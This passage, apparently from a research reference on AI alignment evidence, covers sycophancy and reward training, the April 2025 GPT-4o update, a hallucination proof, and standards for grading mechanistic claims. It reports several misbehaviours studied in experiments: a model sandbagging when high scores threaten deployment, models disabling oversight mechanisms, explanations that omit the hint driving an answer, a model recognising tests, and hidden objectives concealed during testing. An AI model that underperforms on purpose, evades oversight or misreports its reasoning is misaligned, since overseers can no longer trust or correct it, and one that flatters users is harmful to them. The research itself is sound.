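To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then generated N new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selecting by reward would be expected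 to have this effect, but they had measured the bias on answers from a different model, so the test shows that the bias carries over between models.

### Changing the reward

A more direct test is to train the same model with different rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they wrote two grading rubrics for the judge, one favouring the value and the other favouring its opposite. The rubric favouring social harmony, for instance, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

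After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

This is causal evidence, because the two models in each pair differed only in the rubric. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values that made the judge favour sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so the deliberately chosen rubrics added only about two percentage points.

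Preference training can also increase sycophancy when the answers used for training don't look sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Yang and colleagues also found increases at this stage on all three of their tests, but of only 2 to 4 points, so the size of the increase depends on the measure.

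Most of OLMo 3's preference pairs contain no human judgment. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the preferred answer came from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B. Language-model judges and probes detected little sycophancy in the data. A plausible explanation is that DPO makes the model more like the strong model and less like the weak one in general, including in how readily each agrees with users. The study of neutral data supports this. It used DPO to train 15 models on answers from different pairs of models, and the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

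### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model followed an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused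 the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

This explanation is plausible because a moderate change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which behaviour training encourages. Suppose the main reward favours a correction over flattery by 1 point, while user ratings favour flattery by 2 points. If the ratings have 10% of the weight, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.7 points. At 40%, it favours flattery by 0.2 points. Several small changes could also combine to cause this reversal, even if none would cause it alone.

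Comparing the new version with the old one supports the claim that something in the update caused the change, but it can't show which part. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for versions with and without the new reward, and its tests before release had not specifically measured sycophancy. Memory is another credible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a paragraph about the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

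OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for every combination, and give them all the same sycophancy test to separate the effects of just the three named changes. A smaller experiment would remove only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward from the full update. If sycophancy fell to its earlier level, that reward was necessary for the increase given the other changes, though it might not have been sufficient alone.

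### Which part of the objective

"The training objective caused it" can refer to several things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Part | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the loss | Imitate the preferred answers, or contrast them with the rejected ones | Prompts, answer pairs, starting model, amount of training |
| Reward labels | Who judges the answers, or by what rubric | Prompts, candidate answers, training method |
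| Optimiser | The algorithm that pursues the reward | Reward model, starting model, distance moved from it |
| Amount of training | The number of steps, or the penalty for moving away | Everything else, including a matched run with a neutral reward |

The paired rubrics come closest to isolating the effect of the labels, and measuring the same pairs at several training steps shows the effect of more training. The 15 DPO runs varied the source of the answers but kept the form of the loss, so they can't show whether imitating the preferred answers alone would have had the same effect. HAPAX isolates a change in the loss more cleanly, because it kept the text the same and masked the loss on tokens a model could copy.

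The effect of the optimiser is less clear. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with the reward model for Claude 2, using up to 32 answers, made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, while reinforcement learning with the same reward model made Claude 2 more likely to repeat them. But the two experiments started from different models, so the difference may not come from the method. In a better-controlled comparison, they selected from the same answers and changed only the reward, using either the ordinary reward model or the same model with a request for truthfulness added to its prompt. Using the ordinary one consistently led to more sycophantic answers.

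Even a perfect experiment on one part measures that part's effect only for a particular starting model. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the same reward has almost no effect on a model that nearly always corrects the user and a large effect on one that does so about half the time.

### Confident falsehoods: a claim argued by proof

Results from experiments on sycophancy apply to the models that researchers trained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead used a proof to argue that the training objective causes *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

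They compare writing true statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now build a quiz in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The language model can take this quiz if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If it misclassifies a share c of the quiz, then

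rate of false statements ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof is short:

1. Twice the quiz error, 2c, is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of training statements that it rejects.
2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must write accepted errors at least as often as the first share.
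3. The second share is at most δ more than how often the model writes statements that it rejects.
4. Those rejected statements are either errors or valid. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.
5. Adding these up gives 2c ≤ (rate of false statements) + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

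Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls below it. The model therefore rejects every date, which makes c 1/2 and δ 0. The bound guarantees that at least 99.725% of the model's answers will be wrong, and the true figure is 364/365, or 99.726%. If the model always writes "I don't know" and the training text always gives the date, δ is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any wrong answers.

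For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from how often facts appear in training. It extends a result by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

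False training text would probably make matters worse, so assuming error-free text doesn't seriously weaken the argument. The calibration assumption matters more. Kalai and colleagues point out that if δ isn't zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would reduce the usual pretraining loss. A model that has minimised this loss should therefore have a small δ. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time, so it supports the goal of matching the distribution of text as the cause more than any particular architecture.

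However, later training can change calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer a fixed set of questions by lookup and say "I don't know" to the rest. The bound explains why pretraining produces falsehoods, but it doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a deployed chatbot.

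To explain why hallucinations persist, they turn to grading. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly use right-or-wrong grading. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%. (Their paper gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

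This proves that the grading rewards guessing, but not that it made deployed models guess. A benchmark might influence a model because developers train on similar rewards, or because they use benchmark scores to choose which version to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore treats selection by benchmark score as separate from the training reward. Kalai and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in May 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which emphasises the grading argument. Whether that argument applies to deployed models depends on what developers do. Researchers could test the effect of grading by training two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong rewards and one with a penalty for wrong answers, and comparing how often each states falsehoods on new questions.

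## How to grade a mechanistic claim that rests on behaviour alone

Many people who write about AI alignment can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers. They cannot retrain it or remove one of its attention heads. Some still attribute those answers to something inside the model, such as a hidden goal or a deception circuit, or to how its developers trained it. Such claims are justified only as far as inputs and outputs alone can support them.

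### What inputs and outputs can show

Prompts and answers directly support claims about how often a model does something on a stated range of prompts. They also support causal claims about the input, provided that researchers change one feature of the prompt and keep the rest the same. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes such an experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Both versions of the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics. One also included a statement that developers would not deploy the model if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower with that statement, so the statement lowered the score. The comparison doesn't show what happened inside the model, or that the model would underperform without such a statement.

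Summerfield and colleagues compare research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

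A prompt's wording can influence a model's behaviour. In one scheming experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then revealed that the models' developers wanted something else. Some models took an unethical action to achieve the goal, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Running the same scenario without the insistent wording shows how much of the behaviour comes from it.

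Knowing the architecture adds a little to what behaviour can show. Only attention moves information between positions, so if changing an early word changes the next prediction, at least one attention head must be involved. But this is true of almost everything a language model does, so it doesn't identify which head, and the MLP layers may have done the rest of the computation.

### Why more prompts cannot pick out a component

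Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, add their outputs to give a score:

score(x) = a(x) + b(x)

In one model, a(x) = f(x) and b(x) = 0. In another, a(x) = 0 and b(x) = f(x). The two models give the same answer to every possible prompt, yet removing A destroys the behaviour in the first model and changes nothing in the second. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the answers = odds before × P(answers | A does it) / P(answers | B does it)

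The fraction is 1, so the answers don't change the odds, no matter how many there are. Anyone who prefers A is relying on a prior opinion about where such behaviour usually comes from. The tiny XOR network, in which 85 circuits each gave the right outputs, is an extreme case of the same problem.

Behaviour can still count against an explanation that predicts the wrong answers, and it can help choose between two procedures. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of a 2026 website on grading claims about circuits, gives the example of a circuit that completes the documentation of a computer function. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever stands at a fixed distance. Prompts on which these procedures give different answers would distinguish between them, but wouldn't show which attention heads carry out the procedure.

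### A hint that changes the answer but not the explanation

A model's explanation of its own answer may seem to avoid this problem, since it appears to describe what happened inside the model. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested how much such explanations reveal when the cause of the answer is already known.

The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once after a hint saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. The rise in how often the model chose that option measures the hint's effect. Eftekharizadeh then asked the model why it had chosen the hinted option and counted how often its explanation credited the hint.

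| Model | Rise in choosing the hinted option | Explanations that credit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

The models may invent their explanations without using the hint, or they may use the hint while writing the explanation and never mention it. Both accounts predict the same transcripts, so collecting more wouldn't help tell them apart.

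The low percentages also partly reflect the design. Every model had to explain the hinted option, even on questions where it had chosen a different one. On those questions, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint 16.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% when it had followed the hint. The 48-token limit on explanations also cut off a few mentions.

Eftekharizadeh then looked inside the models with three tests, each paired with a control for effects unrelated to what the hint said.

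In the first test, Eftekharizadeh removed or patched components one at a time during the explanation, to see whether a few of them accounted for most of the hint's effect. On one set of questions, the top-ranked components had 2.42 times the effect of random components of the same type from the same layers. On a separate set the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 threshold Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The method could detect a large effect, since 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer itself, with a different kind of hint. The top components for the explanation may just be ones that matter for writing any fluent text.

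For the second test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the probabilities of the explanation's next word by 0.194, while activations from a run whose hint named a different option moved them by 0.189. In a version that also controlled for prompt length, the difference was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The 0.194 shift alone is therefore not good evidence that information about the hint carried over, because activations from another run disturbed the explanation by about the same amount whichever hint they came from.

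In the third test, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the residual stream that represented which option the hint had named. These directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the differences in activations between runs with different hints. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction at the last token before the answer and measured how far the explanation's next-word probabilities moved. The strongest result, from Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the hint. However, the confidence interval excluded zero, and the effect was reliably larger than that of random directions drawn to match the general shape of the activations.

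Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling the labels that recorded which option each hint had named, then fitting new directions in the same way. These directions can't represent the real hint, yet erasing them reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The edits were similar in size, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain this. Most of the effect apparently came from the fitting procedure, or from disturbing that part of the network at all.

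Erasing the direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Qwen3-8B the only clear effect was about 0.01% of a real change. Llama-3.2-1B did pass the criteria when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value instead of erasing it. However, the edit to the hint's direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled one, so the size of the edit alone might explain the pass.

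The explanations may still have used the hint. The scrambled labels left 24 to 39% of the strongest effect unexplained. The edits changed only one position at one early layer, and the hint stayed in the prompt, where later heads could read it directly. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the hint is "not established", which is the right wording for a carrier claim that fails its control.

### Proposals for grading and disclosure

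Several groups have proposed rules for matching claims to evidence. They agree that a measurement inside a model isn't enough on its own to support a claim, but they disagree about what else a good paper must do.

Joshi and colleagues want each claim to state the quantity measured, the intervention that would change it and the rival explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. When a claim about a component is based only on behaviour, those explanations include every other part of the model that could have produced the same answers. Their checklist also requires authors to list what they varied, such as prompts and random seeds, and to say where the claim stops applying.

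Joshi and colleagues also sort verbs by strength. "Is decodable from" suits a probe and "causally affects" suits a patching experiment, while "computes" and "stores" are stronger than either method supports. The sorting is hard to apply consistently. When seven language models regraded the same 186 claims, the share they rated too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues themselves put "encodes" at the highest level in their grading rules and at the lowest in their checklist. Writers can avoid the dispute by saying what they did and what changed.

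Lin and Liu propose that papers disclose their causal claims and assumptions rather than be graded on a scale. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section should then list the assumptions and give, for each, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. Authors should also explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every relevant pathway.

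Lin and Liu's slogan is "validation is not identification". A circuit's high faithfulness score, for example, doesn't show that the model uses that circuit rather than another with the same score. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the thirty papers in their larger audit had presented a validation score as causal support, depending on how they settled disagreements between coders. Lin and Liu accept that sections disclosing assumptions could become boilerplate. A disclosure rule also doesn't rank claims, so a weak claim passes if its assumptions are stated honestly.

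A paper can meet both sets of rules and still be wrong or incomplete. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues therefore want review to continue after publication, on a shared platform that collects replications, negative results and criticisms and records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. They would develop guidelines from that record, but they warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality.

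Mechanistic Validity does assign grades, in five tiers:

1. **Proposed:** the claim is precise and falsifiable and comes with at least one measurement, but no causal evidence.
2. **Causally suggestive:** removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size.
3. **Mechanistically supported:** the mechanism is also sufficient, affects this behaviour more than others, and gives consistent results across prompts, ablation methods or seeds.
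4. **Triangulated:** methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes.
5. **Validated (within scope):** the role of every component is known, and a new quantitative prediction has come true.

Two verdicts are separate from the tiers. A claim is *underdetermined* if rival mechanisms fit the evidence about equally well, and *disconfirmed* if the evidence contradicts it. If a claim about a component rests on behaviour alone, it can be graded "proposed" at most under this scheme. Whether explanations use the hint is underdetermined by the transcripts.

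Mechanistic Validity draws on two medical precedents. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether something causes a disease, including the strength of the association, its consistency and experimental evidence. GRADE, a system from 2004, rates medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, with stated reasons for raising or lowering the rating. Mechanistic Validity takes its named steps between levels from GRADE. Hill meant his considerations to be weighed together, but Mechanistic Validity requires a claim to meet every condition of a tier, and the claim's weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can be graded.

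That strictness prevents a bad measurement from being overlooked because the result is impressive. But the tiers mix how certain a claim is with how completely it explains the behaviour. Fifty successful replications of one ablation would make its effect nearly certain, but the claim would stay in the second tier until someone tested sufficiency. The tiers also fit carrier claims much better than origin claims, because none of them requires retraining a model.

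The proposals can lead to different judgements of the same experiment. Suppose removing a head lowers a model's refusal rate by 30 percentage points, and removing similar heads doesn't change it. Mechanistic Validity would accept this as evidence that the head is necessary. Joshi and colleagues would call "necessary" too strong, because another pathway might produce refusal in other circumstances. Lin and Liu would want any assumptions about such pathways stated. A claim that specifies the test conditions meets all three concerns: "On these prompts, with the other heads intact, removing this head lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points."

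In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then intervene, then check whether the claim holds on different data. Eftekharizadeh's results show why researchers should fix the analysis beforehand. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the hint's direction had a clear effect on a preliminary set of questions, but the effect disappeared on the final set.

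### When behaviour is enough

Many decisions don't need a mechanistic claim. A company choosing between two models for customer service can compare their error rates on realistic requests, and knowing which attention heads produce the errors might not change its choice. A prompt experiment is also enough to find out whether a certain instruction makes a model less honest.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) extends this attitude to research on model internals. The company's interpretability team no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer networks and now judges its work by measurable tasks related to safety. It tries simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It also accepts behavioural tests of understanding, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively.

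Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism, but they had learned that they couldn't take the 0% score at face value.

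This is a good argument against demanding a complete circuit before acting, but it doesn't lower the standard for claiming to have found the mechanism. The 8% shows that changing the direction changes the behaviour, which may be all an auditor needs. Saying that the direction *is* the model's recognition of tests would require evidence that the intervention had no other relevant effect, and Google DeepMind names getting that evidence as a core difficulty. Joshi and colleagues write that success on a test task carries over to new situations only if that success rules out internal explanations that would fail there.

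The example also shows where behavioural evidence is weakest. A score of 0% fits both a well-aligned model and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their case on this ambiguity in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, and argue that many presume evidence that independent testers can't currently supply. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or put bounds on how biased it is, but can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

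How much this matters depends on how reliably a model could conceal its objective. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a hidden objective. If such a model never reveals it in testing, the chance that a model has one is still 1 in 100 after 500 clean tests. If it instead has an independent 1% chance of revealing the objective in each test, it has a 0.7% chance of passing all 500, and the chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective falls to about 1 in 15,000. Behavioural tests can therefore be strong evidence against poorly concealed objectives. They become uninformative as concealment approaches perfection, and their results don't show how reliably a model can conceal an objective. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without looking inside models.

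They propose that developers support safety claims with a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and that an independent verifier reproduce all three. This would be an improvement, but it has two gaps. First, the suggested minimum standards don't include a control like the scrambled labels, so a developer could meet them with an effect that isn't specific to the property being tested. Second, the pilot covers claims that a model reliably does something, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, whereas the claim that motivates their argument is that a model has no hidden objective.

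Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that interpretability depends on behavioural analysis. It must to some extent, since explaining refusal requires a sound measurement of when the model refuses. If that measurement mixes several behaviours, the results of an ablation study that uses it will mix them too.

### A scale for carrier and origin claims

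The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. It borrows the idea of tiers but puts carrier and origin claims in separate columns because different experiments test them. In the scale, X is a component, C is a suspected cause in the architecture, data or objective, F is a feature of the prompt, and Y is the behaviour.

| Grade | | Carrier claim | Origin claim |
|---|---|---|---|
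| 1. Behavioural correlation | Minimum evidence | A measured rate of Y on stated prompts | Models that differ in C also differ in Y |
| | Wording | "The model does Y on N% of these prompts. X is one possible carrier." | "Models with C do Y more often. C is one possible reason." |
| | Next test | Change one feature of the prompt | Compare one model before and after the relevant training stage |
| 2. Controlled behavioural comparison | Minimum evidence | Prompts that differ only in F get different answers | The same model does Y more after a training stage than before it |
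| | Wording | "F raises Y by N points. The component responsible is unknown." | "Y rose during this stage. The part of the stage responsible is unknown." |
| | Next test | Look for F in the activations, with a control task | Estimate which data or rewards contributed |
| 3. Lead inside the model or data | Minimum evidence | A probe or similar measure of X beats a matched control | Influence scores or a data search single out C |
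| | Wording | "F is decodable from X", or "X's activity predicts Y" | "C is a candidate for having taught Y" |
| | Next test | Ablate or patch X, and matched controls | Retrain without C, and without an equal amount of random data |
| 4. Controlled intervention | Minimum evidence | Changing X affects Y more than control changes of equal size do, and more than it affects other behaviours | Matched retraining changes only C, and the effect exceeds the variation between seeds |
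| | Wording | "On these prompts, with the rest of the network intact, X contributes to Y." | "In this training recipe, C raises Y by N points." |
| | Next test | Patch in the other direction, change the ablation method, look for backups | Vary C together with another suspected cause |
| 5. Converging interventions | Minimum evidence | Removal, restoration and other methods support one account on new prompts, and an advance prediction comes true | Retraining gives consistent results across several models and recipes, with interactions measured |
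| | Wording | "X carries Y in this model over this range of prompts." | "C causes Y across these recipes", with any interaction stated |
| | Next test | Search for other circuits that do the same, and test outside the range | Repeat at a larger scale or with a different recipe |

A carrier claim that rests on behaviour alone can't rise above grade 2, and the wording at that grade doesn't credit any component. An origin claim can reach the top grade without anyone looking inside a model, because researchers can change the suspected cause and retrain. The experiment that compared insecure code with the teaching version, for example, did this and measured only behaviour. Claims at the lower grades are there because nobody intervened on the suspected cause, not because the evidence is behavioural.

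Grading some rows takes judgement. Removal and restoration can disagree, as with the AND and OR gates, but a paper can still reach grade 5 if its account explains both results. If an intervention fails its control, the claim keeps the grade it already had, and the failed test supports only the verdict "not established". Claims that a behaviour originates in the architecture usually have no equivalent of influence scores, so researchers may go straight from grade 1 to a matched architecture swap.

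### Rewording three claims

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests stating each claim next to the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. The examples below do this, with N and M as placeholders for the writer's numbers.

Summerfield and colleagues quote a paper which said its transcripts made it very clear that "models understand that they are scheming". If the researchers compared prompts with and without the insistence on the goal, the evidence would reach grade 2:

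> The model disabled an oversight mechanism in N% of runs when instructed to achieve its goal at all costs, compared with M% without that instruction. In its written reasoning, it described this as a way to reach the goal. The runs do not show which internal process produced the action, or whether the written reasoning reflects that process.

Another common kind of sentence is "The model hides the real reason for its answers." For Qwen3-8B and the planted hint, a grade 2 version would be:

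The hint made the model give the hinted answer 65 percentage points more often, but only 6.4% of the explanations credited the hint. These results do not show whether the model used the hint when writing the explanations.

"The model learned to deceive from stories about AI" is an origin claim. If its only support is that the model deceives and that such stories are common in training text, it doesn't even reach grade 1, which requires a comparison between models:

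> The model chose the deceptive option in N% of scenarios. Stories about deceptive AI in its training data are one possible reason, but nobody has tested this by comparing the model with one trained on fewer such stories.

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues supports a stronger claim about a different model: "Filtering out most discussion of AI before training lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters." The claim falls just short of grade 4 because they trained only one model of each kind.
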